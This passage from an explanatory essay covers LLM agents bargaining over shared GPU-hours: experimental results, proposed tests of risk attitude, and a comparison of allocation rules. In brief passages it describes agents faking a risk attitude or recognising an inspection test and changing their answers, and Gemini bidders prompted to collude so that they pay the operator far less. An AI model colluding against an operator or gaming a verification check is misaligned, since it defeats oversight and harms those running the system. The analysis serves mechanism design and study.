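| Model | Average offer | Smallest share it would accept, on average |
|---|---|---|
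| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Araujo and Uhlig call offers above half altruistic, but risk aversion could also produce them. Suppose the proposer thinks the responder's minimum demand is equally likely to be anything from zero to the whole pool, as in the model from Agranov and colleagues. A proposer with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) γ then does best by offering a fraction 1/(2−γ) of the pool. A risk-neutral proposer offers half, while one with γ = 0.5 offers 67%. Many of the AI models explained their generous offers as a way to avoid rejection.

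Still, no fixed γ fits the rest of the results. At a stake of $10, Llama 3.3 70B gave away about 92% when it played for itself against another AI, but about 20% when it advised a person. As the stakes rose to $10,000, four of the six models offered a smaller percentage. A CRRA proposer with these beliefs would offer the same percentage at every stake, and a CARA proposer would offer a larger percentage as the stakes grew. Most of these models were small and open, and the newest, GPT-5 mini, dates from 2025.

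*From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 tasks in which buyers and sellers negotiate a price and other terms, such as delivery time or lease length. The models nearly always reached a deal, but on average their deals captured only 57% to 67% of the possible joint gain.

At most 8.9% of any model's agreements counted as both efficient and fair, even though the fairness test was lenient. An efficient deal over 60 GPU-hours could be as uneven as about 17/43 and still count as fair. About 21% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's agreements were close to efficient, but more than half of those were too lopsided to pass the fairness test.

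AgenticPay gives every agent utility that is linear in money, so curvature in the assigned preferences can't explain the unequal splits. If two such agents would each get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution would split the gain equally. However, these figures combine one-to-one negotiations with markets in which several buyers or sellers compete, and competition can justify a lopsided deal. Since unequal splits are common even without any difference in assigned curvature, an experiment on risk attitude needs a risk-neutral comparison group.

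### When the same conduct appears whatever the stakes

Some recent models share equally even when nothing is at risk. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), six players start with 40 units each and can contribute to a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool doesn't reach a target of 120 units, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with a known probability. An equal share of that target is 20 units each.

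In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target half the time when the risk was 90%, and never when it was 10%. Groups of GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed about 20 units each at both levels. Strong risk aversion could explain this, since an agent with γ above about 0.85 prefers a sure 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. But it can't explain why the three models other than Luna contributed about as much when the risk was zero. A fifth model, Grok 4.20, contributed even more.

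Huynh and colleagues then told the agents that only their own cash payoff mattered. At zero risk, Haiku's average contribution fell from about 20 units to 0.3, and Flash-Lite's fell from about 20 to 1.4. At 10% risk, both still contributed about 20. When asked in a separate session which strategy earned more on average, Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna mostly answered correctly, but they didn't act on those answers in the game. Experimenters therefore can't assume that an agent that understands a bargaining problem will bargain accordingly.

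Tests with groups of identical agents can also miss a weakness that appears in mixed groups. Groups of six Flash-Lite agents always reached the target. When one Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually stopped contributing in the last round.

Other recent tests cast doubt on whether agents use the information that bargaining theory relies on. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate car sales. Agents given information about the other side identified its priorities correctly but didn't reliably benefit. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the seller did worse than with no information, and the buyer did better. The first price proposed predicted the final deal much better than the agents' preferences did. If a bold agent can't exploit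 what it knows about a cautious one, caution may be less of a disadvantage than theory predicts.

Agents may also ignore their fallbacks, meaning what they would get without a deal. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, studied five-party negotiations in which a deal needed four votes. The rate of agreements in which some party accepted less than its fallback was 68% for GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning and 15% with it. It was zero for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning. Bargaining theory is of little help with an agent that accepts a deal worse than no deal, so a test of risk attitude should use models that reject such deals.

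*LLM Rationalis?* found that people settled at $230,000, the middle of the bargaining range, while two small GPT models drifted toward the seller's minimum of $225,000 whether they played buyer or seller. Further training can change these habits.

In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), human buyers opened near the middle, while model buyers opened at the seller's minimum. Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model trained to bargain as a buyer earned nearly twice the reward of GPT-5.4.

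### The closest tests of risk attitude

*LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) came closest to varying risk attitude. Two agents divided bandwidth and processor capacity between a service that tolerates delay and one that doesn't. Both agents planned for the average delay in one condition and for the worst cases in the other. Planning for the worst cases cut violations of the stricter delay limit from 11 to zero in 200 negotiations, but reduced energy savings. However, the two agents planned the same way in each condition, and Chergui and colleagues report delays and energy use, not how much each agent got.

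*Unanimously acceptable agreements for negotiation teams in unpredictable domains* (2016) describes an experiment with teams that mixed cautious, neutral and bold members. The members were conventional programs, however, and the experiment measured the team's joint utility.

Telling a language model to be cautious may have little effect on how it acts. In Feng and colleagues' auction experiment, models told to seek risk set higher minimum prices, but models told to avoid risk set nearly the same prices as those given no instruction. Stating a preference as a number may work better. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models and wrote each agent's discount factor, a measure of patience, into its prompt. These factors accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design could explain. The result concerns patience rather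 than risk, but it suggests that a preference stated as a number can affect the split.

### Giving each agent a chosen curve

An experimenter can assign curvature by converting each agent's GPU-hours to points with the same formula in every period and instructing the agent to maximize its total points. A score of 100 × (x/60)^(1−γ) for x GPU-hours gives the following conversion.

| Hours in a period | Points, γ = 0 | Points, γ = 0.5 | Points, γ = 0.95 |
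|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 28.9 | 88.3 |
| 20 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 94.7 |
| 30 | 50 | 70.7 | 96.6 |
| 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Battaglini and Palfrey had to infer their students' γ from play, but here the experimenter sets γ in advance and can change it for one agent while keeping the model, wording and order of proposers the same. Scoring in points also avoids the problem with the students' cash totals, because a period without hours greatly lowers the score of an agent with high γ, however well it does later.

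Paying people in lottery tickets can set the curvature of their utility in a similar way. But people bring their own risk attitudes, remember earlier matches and can't replay the same match with a different γ. An AI agent can start each match in a new session, and the experimenter can replay the match thousands of times.

One weakness of the method is that any aversion an agent has to risk in its points raises the overall curvature above the assigned level. For example, an agent with its own γ of 0.12 and an assigned γ of 0.5 would have an overall γ of 0.56. The method also tests only whether an agent acts on a curve it has been given, not whether caution learned in training affects its bargaining. Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment with agents trained to have different risk attitudes and rewarded directly in hours.

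*MAGPIE* (2025) already includes a task in which agents negotiate over GPUs using written utility scores. In one example, an agent's score rises from 1 for fewer than 75 GPUs to 5 for at least 90. Replacing these steps with the smooth curves above would turn the task into a test of risk attitude.

### Predictions for committees whose members are alike

The main experiment would use three agents, 60 GPU-hours per period and Battaglini and Palfrey's procedure. The agents would propose divisions in multiples of five hours, so that researchers can solve the model numerically for every condition before collecting data. All three agents would have a γ of 0, 0.5 or 0.95, and δ would be 0.75 or 0.83. Half the matches would start from 20/20/20 and half from 60/0/0. At first, the agents should see only the current status quo and proposal, because memory would let them reward and punish each other.

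The next table shows what a proposer can expect from each of three actions, expressed as a steady number of hours per period. The figure for sharing with a partner holds if two-member coalitions then rotate, as they do on the restricted menu described earlier.

| γ | δ | Take everything, then rotation | Share with one partner, then rotation | Equal division that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 30 | 24 | 20 |
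| 0 | 0.83 | 26.8 | 22.9 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 15 | 19.2 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 12 | 17.5 | 20 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | less than a second | 21 minutes | 20 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | less than a second | 8 minutes | 20 |

At either δ, risk-neutral committees should abandon an equal division, while committees with γ = 0.95 should want to keep it. Patience should matter most at γ = 0.5, where the advantage of an equal division over sharing with one partner grows from 0.8 hours at δ = 0.75 to 2.5 hours at the other δ. The 0.8-hour advantage is narrow enough that small mistakes could decide the outcome.

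At δ = 0.83, the rates given earlier for Battaglini and Palfrey's solution are a useful benchmark. For example, a committee with γ = 0.95 should keep an equal division for the whole match about 89% of the time, while a risk-neutral one should nearly always abandon it in the first period. Other equilibria exist, so a different rate wouldn't prove that the agents are irrational. But if equal division is just as common at all three values of γ, selfish risk aversion can't be the main reason for it.

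### Predictions for mixed committees

With three values of γ, there are seven kinds of mixed committee and three uniform ones. Testing each with two values of δ gives 20 conditions. About 400 matches per condition would be enough to detect a 10-percentage-point difference in how often matches end in equal division. With one proposal and three votes per period, the experiment would need roughly 160,000 model calls.

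Theory doesn't give a unique prediction for mixed committees that vote repeatedly, so the experiment should also include one-time bargaining. After a failed proposal, the talks would continue with probability δ. Otherwise they would end and everyone would get nothing. The table gives the predicted average hours for a committee with one member of each type, if members can propose any division.

| Voting rule | δ | Member with γ = 0 | Member with γ = 0.5 | Member with γ = 0.95 |
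|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.75 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 17.8 |
| Majority | 0.83 | 20.0 | 22.9 | 17.1 |
| Unanimity | 0.75 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 8.6 |
| Unanimity | 0.83 | 36.2 | 17.6 | 6.2 |

Under majority rule, the moderately cautious member (γ = 0.5) should do best. At δ = 0.83, both it and the risk-neutral member win the vote of the most cautious member (γ = 0.95) by offering a few seconds of compute. When the most cautious member proposes, it offers the moderately cautious member about 8.8 hours, because the risk-neutral member would demand 16.6. Under unanimity, a proposer needs both of the other votes, so the risk-neutral member's higher demand becomes an advantage.

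Changing the voting rule should therefore move about 16 hours to the risk-neutral member at δ = 0.83. An effect this large should be easy to detect even if the agents make many mistakes. If it doesn't appear, the agents probably aren't using each other's fallbacks and risk attitudes the way the theory assumes.

The agents in a mixed committee should at first all be copies of one model, with their positions and the order of proposals randomized. Otherwise, differences between models could hide the effect of γ. When Liang and Xu had copies of the same model negotiate, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models and 70% for Alibaba's. Adding people to the committee would complicate the test further. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, found that people offered less to a GPT-based agent than to another person.

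### Separating caution from other reasons to share

A lottery test before and after each match would show whether an agent acts on its assigned γ. The gamble shouldn't include zero hours, because an agent with γ = 0.95 would give up nearly everything to avoid it. Offered an even chance of 60 hours or 5, the three types should switch from the gamble to a sure amount when that amount reaches 32.5, 24.9 and 18.0 hours. After the match, the experimenter should repeat the test both in the same session and in a new one. If the answer changes only in the same session, the match has affected the agent's attitude.

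To test whether the agents value equality, the experimenter would have them vote once between 30/30/0 and 20/20/20, with no later periods. A selfish agent in the pair offered 30 hours each prefers 30 to 20 at every γ. If it votes for 20/20/20, it gives up 10 hours and the excluded agent gains 20. The choice described earlier between 40/20/0 and 20/20/20 can detect weaker preferences for equality, because the agent with 20 hours in the first split gets 20 either way.

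Another vote could distinguish caution from short-sightedness and from a taste for equality. Suppose the status quo is 20/20/20, and a programmed member proposes a 30/30/0 split that gives the agent 30 hours. The experimenter tells the agent that an equal division will last if it votes no, but that if it votes yes, each later proposer, including the agent, will take the whole pool. At δ = 0.83, voting yes is worth a steady 21.7 hours to a risk-neutral agent but only 9.5 to one with γ = 0.5.

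| Type of agent | Vote at γ = 0 | Vote at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and looks ahead | Yes | No |
| Selfish and short-sighted | Yes | Yes |
| Strong taste for equality | No | No |

The programmed members' future behavior is known, so this vote also avoids the problem of multiple equilibria. It directly tests whether an agent protects an equal division to avoid the risk of getting nothing in later periods, which the Princeton experiment couldn't establish.

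Finally, an agent might repeat an answer it has read. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through the split between a risk-neutral agent and one with square-root utility, and gives the risk-neutral agent two thirds. A model that has seen this example could propose 40/20 without bargaining. Araujo and Uhlig judged from their models' explanations that copying published results played little or no role, but a model's explanation isn't reliable evidence of how it reached its answer.

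A disguised version could describe three clinics sharing 84 hours of scanner time, without using game theory terms. Each clinic's points would depend on its fraction of the total, so the predicted percentages wouldn't change. For two agents, the experimenter could also use an unfamiliar value such as γ = 0.37, for which the Nash solution gives the cautious agent 23.2 of 60 hours. Changing the fallback would be a stronger test. With the automatic 15-hour fallback from the earlier example, the agent with γ = 0.5 should get about 35 hours. If it still settles for 20, it is probably repeating the familiar answer or ignoring its fallback.

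## Choosing a division rule when risk attitudes differ or are misstated

Experimenters can give each agent a known risk attitude, but in practice the agent's owner chooses it. An owner who knows how the division rule works may choose an attitude that wins the agent more hours, or make the agent appear to have one. Rules differ in how strongly they reward this, and those that reward it least have other drawbacks.

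### The gain from sending a bolder agent

Under the Nash rule, the more risk-averse agent gets the smaller share, so a principal gains by sending an agent less risk-averse than the principal. Suppose both principals have γ = 0.5 and both agents get nothing without a deal. The table shows how many of the 60 GPU-hours the first principal gets.

| First principal's agent | Other agent has γ = 0.5 | Other agent is risk-neutral |
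|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 30 | 20 |
| Risk-neutral | 40 | 30 |

Either principal gains 10 hours by switching to a risk-neutral agent, whatever the other does. If both switch, the split returns to 30/30.

A principal who actually sends a bolder agent is also bound by its decisions. A risk-neutral agent that can either accept 30 hours or hold out for a 70% chance of 45 will hold out. To a principal with γ = 0.5, that gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 22 hours. The ideal agent for this principal would appear risk-neutral to the other side but still accept the 30 hours.

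### When both sides misstate their preferences

*Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) analyzes the Nash rule when it is applied to utility functions that the parties report themselves. According to the summary in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002), each party does best to report the least concave utility function that fits its preferences, whatever the other reports. For a single resource, that function is a straight line, so the parties split it equally.

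A cautious agent facing a risk-neutral one gets 30 hours of compute if both report their risk attitudes strategically, but only 20 if both report honestly. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, calls the strategic outcome biased toward the more risk-averse party, because only that party can exaggerate. A designer who thinks caution shouldn't reduce anyone's share may welcome this bias.

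The result depends on a ban on risk-seeking reports. Gómez lifts the ban and assumes that a coin toss decides who gets everything if the reports are too risk-seeking for the Nash rule to work. The rule always gives each party at least half of its maximum reported utility, so a principal can demand at least 45 of the 60 hours by reporting that 45 are only half as good as 60. The other party must then accept at most 15 hours or take the coin toss. If both principals really have γ = 0.5, they value the coin toss at 15 hours, and any split between 15/45 and 45/15 can be an equilibrium. Whoever commits to a report first has the advantage, so a designer who uses reported preferences should collect them simultaneously and reject risk-seeking ones.

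With several resources, the parties can also lie about which ones they want. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) shows that one equilibrium is the division the parties would reach if they had equal budgets and bought what they truly wanted at market prices. Suppose they divide 60 GPU-hours and 60 units of storage. One party would spend two thirds of any budget on GPU-hours, and the other would spend two thirds on storage. The first then gets 40 GPU-hours and 20 units of storage, and the second gets the reverse. Both prefer this to half of everything, even though both reported strategically. However, other equilibria exist, and no report is best against every opponent.

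### When it pays to seem cautious

Bargainers sometimes gain by seeming more risk-averse. In *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, Osborne studies a standoff in which two parties make incompatible demands and get nothing until one concedes. For example, two agents might each demand 40 of the 60 hours, so that whoever concedes gets 20. Neither knows exactly how risk-averse the other is, and more risk-averse agents concede earlier.

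A cautious agent will keep waiting only if its opponent seems likely to concede soon. In equilibrium, each side must concede fast enough to keep the other willing to wait, so opponents concede faster against cautious agents. With demands of 40 hours, they concede about 21% faster against agents with γ = 0.5 over their total hours than against risk-neutral ones. The benefit goes to bolder agents that opponents mistake for cautious ones, because they can hold out while their opponents concede early. If agents can choose their opening demands, a bold agent would therefore gain by copying a cautious agent's demand.

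Osborne's result holds when the two sides come from separate groups, such as training jobs and customer services. If all the agents come from one group, an agent is better off when its potential opponents are more risk-averse, as it is under the Nash rule. A principal would therefore need to know a lot about the setting to decide which way to misstate its risk attitude.

Majority voting gives a more general reason to seem cautious. *Strategic Delegation and Voting Rules* (Harstad, 2008) models districts that send delegates to vote on a shared project and divide its costs. A delegate who is reluctant to approve the project can negotiate better terms, but an enthusiastic one is more likely to be in the winning coalition. Districts therefore choose reluctant delegates when the rules require a large majority and enthusiastic ones when a small majority is enough.

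Harstad's delegates differ in how much they want the project rather than in risk aversion, but caution involves a similar trade-off. In the one-time committee vote described earlier, with a 10% chance of breakdown after each failed proposal, a principal facing two risk-neutral agents does best by choosing a moderately cautious agent. Even when all three agents have γ = 0.5, raising one agent's γ to about 0.86 increases that agent's average from 20 hours to 22.2.

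Each principal thus has a reason to make its agent somewhat more cautious than the others. If all three do so equally, each again averages 20 hours, but the proposer has to give up fewer hours to win each vote. The proposer keeps 42 hours if all three agents are risk-neutral, 50.7 if all have γ = 0.5, and all but about eight minutes if all have γ = 0.86. If principals compete to make their agents appear cautious, the committee could end up giving nearly all the hours to one agent, which truly cautious principals would hate.

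### Owners who set their agents' preferences

A software agent's attitude to risk can be changed before a negotiation more easily than a person's, because its owner can change the prompt, switch models or retrain it. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study owners who tell learning agents what to aim for and then let them play repeatedly. The owners in effect play a second game, in which each owner's move is what it tells its agent.

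In one example, two firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit. If both tell their agents the truth, each earns 1/36. If only one firm understates its cost, reporting 3/8, its agent produces more, the other firm's agent cuts back, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. But in equilibrium both firms report 2/5, and each earns 1/50, 28% less than if both had been honest.

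In the Nash split of a fixed pool, two principals that both choose risk-neutral agents lose no hours compared with two honest ones. The production example shows that this isn't guaranteed when the agents' behavior affects how much there is to share. A rule that makes honesty the best policy for people may also fail to do so when they act through agents. In a companion paper, Kolumbus and Nisan find that owners gain by lying to their learning agents in second-price auctions, where human bidders have no reason to lie.

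Instructions may not be enough to make an agent bolder. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on whether its items sold, what they sold for after accounting for asking prices, or what the agent paid as a buyer. The model mattered more. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12. The employees rated the deals as equally fair whichever model represented them.

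*Agentic Interactions* (2026) found a larger role for instructions in an experimental marketplace where people wrote their own. Results varied systematically with who had written the instructions, and some people were better than others at getting an agent to pursue their goals. Requiring every agent to have the same γ could therefore still leave shares unequal if some principals have better models or write better instructions.

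Delegation may also change what principals ask for. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews experiments in which people bargained more fairly through a programmed agent than in person. One explanation is that choosing a program in advance keeps people from reacting emotionally to the other side's moves. But the review cites other work in which delegation led to more selfish behavior and even cheating.

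### What the other side can verify

A bolder agent gets more under the Nash rule only if the other side knows it is bold. If both principals secretly switch to risk-neutral agents, each agent may assume its opponent has γ = 0.5 and demand 40 hours. The demands total 80 hours, which is more than is available, so if neither agent backs down, both get nothing.

The parties could let a trusted third party check each agent's weights and instructions and test how it chooses between lotteries. This would expose an agent that only pretends to be risk-neutral, provided that the agent doesn't recognize the test and change its answers. But a cautious principal could still send an agent that really is risk-neutral, and the inspection would help that principal by proving the agent's risk neutrality to the other side. To remove this advantage, the designer would have to control the choice of agent, for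 instance by having the same model with the same settings bargain for everyone.

DiGiovanni, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers broader kinds of commitment. In this model, agents can commit before bargaining to a program that sets their demands based on what they learn about the other agent's program. For example, an agent might demand everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least half.

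A program could also make risk attitudes irrelevant by committing each agent to accept a 30/30 split from any agent with the same commitment and to refuse less than 30 from anyone else. DiGiovanni suggests putting norms of impartial bargaining in a model specification that outsiders can audit, and verifying commitments with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings.

An agent might also use commitments aggressively, rushing to lock in a high demand before the other can respond. The other might then refuse to receive information about such commitments, so that they cannot influence it. If both do this, they may end up with incompatible demands.

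The model doesn't predict a particular split. It assumes that commitments are fully credible and that the agents have no private information, so it leaves out much of the problem of misstated risk attitudes. DiGiovanni expects that relaxing these assumptions wouldn't change which measures against conflict look most promising. That seems less certain for compute sharing, where owners may want to hide their agents' true risk attitudes.

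### A guaranteed minimum of 10 hours

A designer can also reduce the effect of risk attitudes without measuring them. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that each agent automatically gets 10 GPU-hours if the talks fail. Agent 1 has γ = 0.5 and agent 2 is risk-neutral. If agent 1 gets x hours, its gain is proportional to √x − √10, and agent 2's gain is 60 − x − 10, or 50 − x. The Nash rule maximizes

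(√x − √10)(50 − x).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

(50 − x)/(2√x) = √x − √10, or 3x − 2√10·√x − 50 = 0.

This is a quadratic equation in √x. Its positive solution is √x = 5.27, so x is 27.8. The split changes from 20/40 to 27.8/32.2.

The first few guaranteed hours have the most effect.

| Guaranteed hours for each agent | Agent 1, γ = 0.5 | Agent 2, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 |
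| 1 | 22.9 | 37.1 |
| 5 | 25.9 | 34.1 |
| 10 | 27.8 | 32.2 |
| 20 | 29.5 | 30.5 |

The effect is even greater for an extremely cautious agent. With γ = 0.95, agent 1 gets about 3 hours without a guarantee and about 26 with a guarantee of 10.

The minimum also weakens the incentive to misstate risk attitudes. Agent 1's principal gains 10 hours by switching to a risk-neutral agent when there is no minimum, but only 2.2 hours when the minimum is 10 hours.

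The guarantee has to apply when talks fail. Requiring every agreement to give each agent at least 10 hours would leave the split at 20/40, which already meets that requirement. It would help only an agent that would otherwise get less than 10 hours, such as the one with γ = 0.95.

The drawback is that the operator has to keep 20 hours available for the two guarantees, even if one agent has little use for its share. The other 40 hours may go unused if the agents fail to agree, which may happen more often because they lose less when it does.

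In a committee that votes every period, a guaranteed minimum protects agents in bad periods, but it can also undermine equal division because agents have less to lose if sharing ends. Suppose each of three agents with γ = 0.5 is guaranteed 10 of the 60 hours, so a proposer can take at most 40. A rotating 40/10/10 split is worth as much to each agent as a steady 17.8 hours per period, compared with 6.7 for a rotating 60/0/0 split. At δ = 0.83, a proposer that takes 40 hours and lets the rotation continue can expect the equivalent of 20.9 hours per period, slightly more than the 20 from a lasting equal division. Without the minimum, taking all 60 hours and letting the rotation continue would be worth only 12.0 hours per period.

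### Bidding in proportion

If agents can pay, a designer can let them bid for the resource. Under the Kelly mechanism, which Frank Kelly introduced for sharing network capacity, each agent pays its bid and receives a share of the resource equal to its share of the total bids. An agent that bids $20 when the bids total $60 gets a third of a 60-hour pool, or 20 hours. Its net gain is the value of those hours minus its bid.

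Suppose two agents both value an hour at $2. In equilibrium, each bids $30 and gets 30 hours worth $60, for a net gain of $30. If the second agent values an hour at only $1, the equilibrium bids are $26.67 and $13.33, which buy 40 and 20 hours. The hours are then worth $100 in total, compared with $90 under equal shares and $120 if the first agent had them all. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) notes that selfish bidding in this mechanism always achieves at least three quarters of the best possible total value.

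If an agent can predict the other bids, its dislike of risk doesn't affect the split, because the outcome is then certain. The split does depend on how quickly extra hours lose value to each agent. Suppose both agents value the whole pool at $120, but one agent's value grows with the square root of its hours and the other's grows in proportion to its hours. In equilibrium, the first agent gets 25.9 hours and the second gets 34.1. A 15/45 split would give the highest total value, so in this case the agent that gains less from extra hours gets more than is efficient.

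Owners can manipulate this mechanism too. In the example with values of $2 and $1, the first owner could tell its bidding agent that an hour is worth $4. If the agents reach the equilibrium for the values they are given, the first agent gets 48 hours instead of 40, and its owner's net gain rises from $53 to $58. Owners with more money can also afford higher bids, even if their work is no more important.

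Yao and colleagues tested the mechanism with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two copies bid simultaneously in separate sessions, without seeing each other's instructions or reasoning. When prompted to maximize their profit in the current round only, they settled on the equilibrium bids. When prompted to seek the highest total over many rounds, without further advice, they changed their bids slowly, and the results depended on their random first bids.

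A third prompt, for a 10-round game, explained that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, the shares would stay the same and everyone would pay less. It advised the agents to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. Converted to the example of two agents that value an hour at $2, the bidding went as follows.

1. Both agents started at the equilibrium bid of $30, for a net gain of $30.
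2. The first agent cut its bid to $6 and the second cut its bid to $12. The first got only 20 hours, but its net gain rose to $34.
3. The first agent decided to stay at $6, reasoning that both would gain $54 if the other matched it.

Over three trials, the agents moved closer to the outcome with the highest combined gain. The prompt had told them how to collude, so the experiment shows that they could carry out the strategy but not that they would have thought of it themselves. If both agents bid $6, total payments to the operator would fall from $60 to $12.

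Collusion could also affect who gets the compute. If both agents scale down their equilibrium bids by the same factor, the split doesn't change. But if they match each other's bids, as the prompt advised, they split the hours 30/30 instead of 40/20 when one agent values hours twice as much as the other.

With more than two agents, cooperation worked only when the agents could see each other's individual bids. When they saw only the total, they behaved somewhat erratically, even though the total was all they needed to calculate the best bid. An operator could therefore discourage collusion by publishing only the total, but the bids might be less predictable.

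### Comparing the rules

The table compares the rules when one agent has γ = 0.5 and the others are risk-neutral. The voting figures are for one-time votes with a very small chance of breakdown after each failed proposal.

| Rule | Cautious agent's hours | Equal share | Profitable misstatement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 30 | 30 | None | Hours go to agents that need them less |
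| Nash rule, no minimum | 20 | 30 | Seem bolder | Caution is expensive |
| Nash rule, 10-hour minimum | 27.8 | 30 | Seem bolder, for a small gain | The operator must reserve hours |
| Majority, three agents | 23.1 on average | 20 | Seem more cautious, up to a point | One agent may get nothing |
| Unanimity, three agents | 12 | 20 | Seem bolder | Deadlock |
| Kelly mechanism, equal values of $2 an hour | 30 | 30 | None in this case, but possible if values differ | Agents need money and may collude |

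For the Kelly mechanism, the table assumes that the agent's caution is purely a dislike of risk.

Requiring unanimity can lead to deadlock because it rewards stubbornness. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, add a stage to each round of bargaining in which members can try to commit to rejecting any offer below a chosen amount. Each commitment holds only with some probability. If three members are dividing 60 hours and two successfully commit to getting at least 25 each, the proposer can keep at most 10 and may prefer to wait for a round in which a commitment fails.

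Under unanimity, the model always has an equilibrium with delay, and the delays get worse as the group grows. If a proposal can pass with one member opposed, no equilibrium of the kind studied has delay, because members who demand too much risk being left out. Requiring four votes out of five could therefore prevent deadlock while still making it hard to exclude anyone but the most demanding agent. An agent can still end up with nothing, so one that provides an essential service would also need a guaranteed minimum.

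Equal shares are the safest choice if the designer can't verify risk attitudes. Their main drawback is that some compute may go to an agent that values it less, and trade can reduce this problem. Suppose two agents start with 30 hours each, which the first values at $2 an hour and the second at $1. The first can buy the second's 30 hours for $45, which leaves each agent $15 better off and gives all the compute to the one that values it more. Their risk attitudes may still affect the price, but they would be bargaining over a gain of $30 instead of a pool worth up to $120. Neither agent can end up worse off than with its original 30 hours, because either can refuse to trade.
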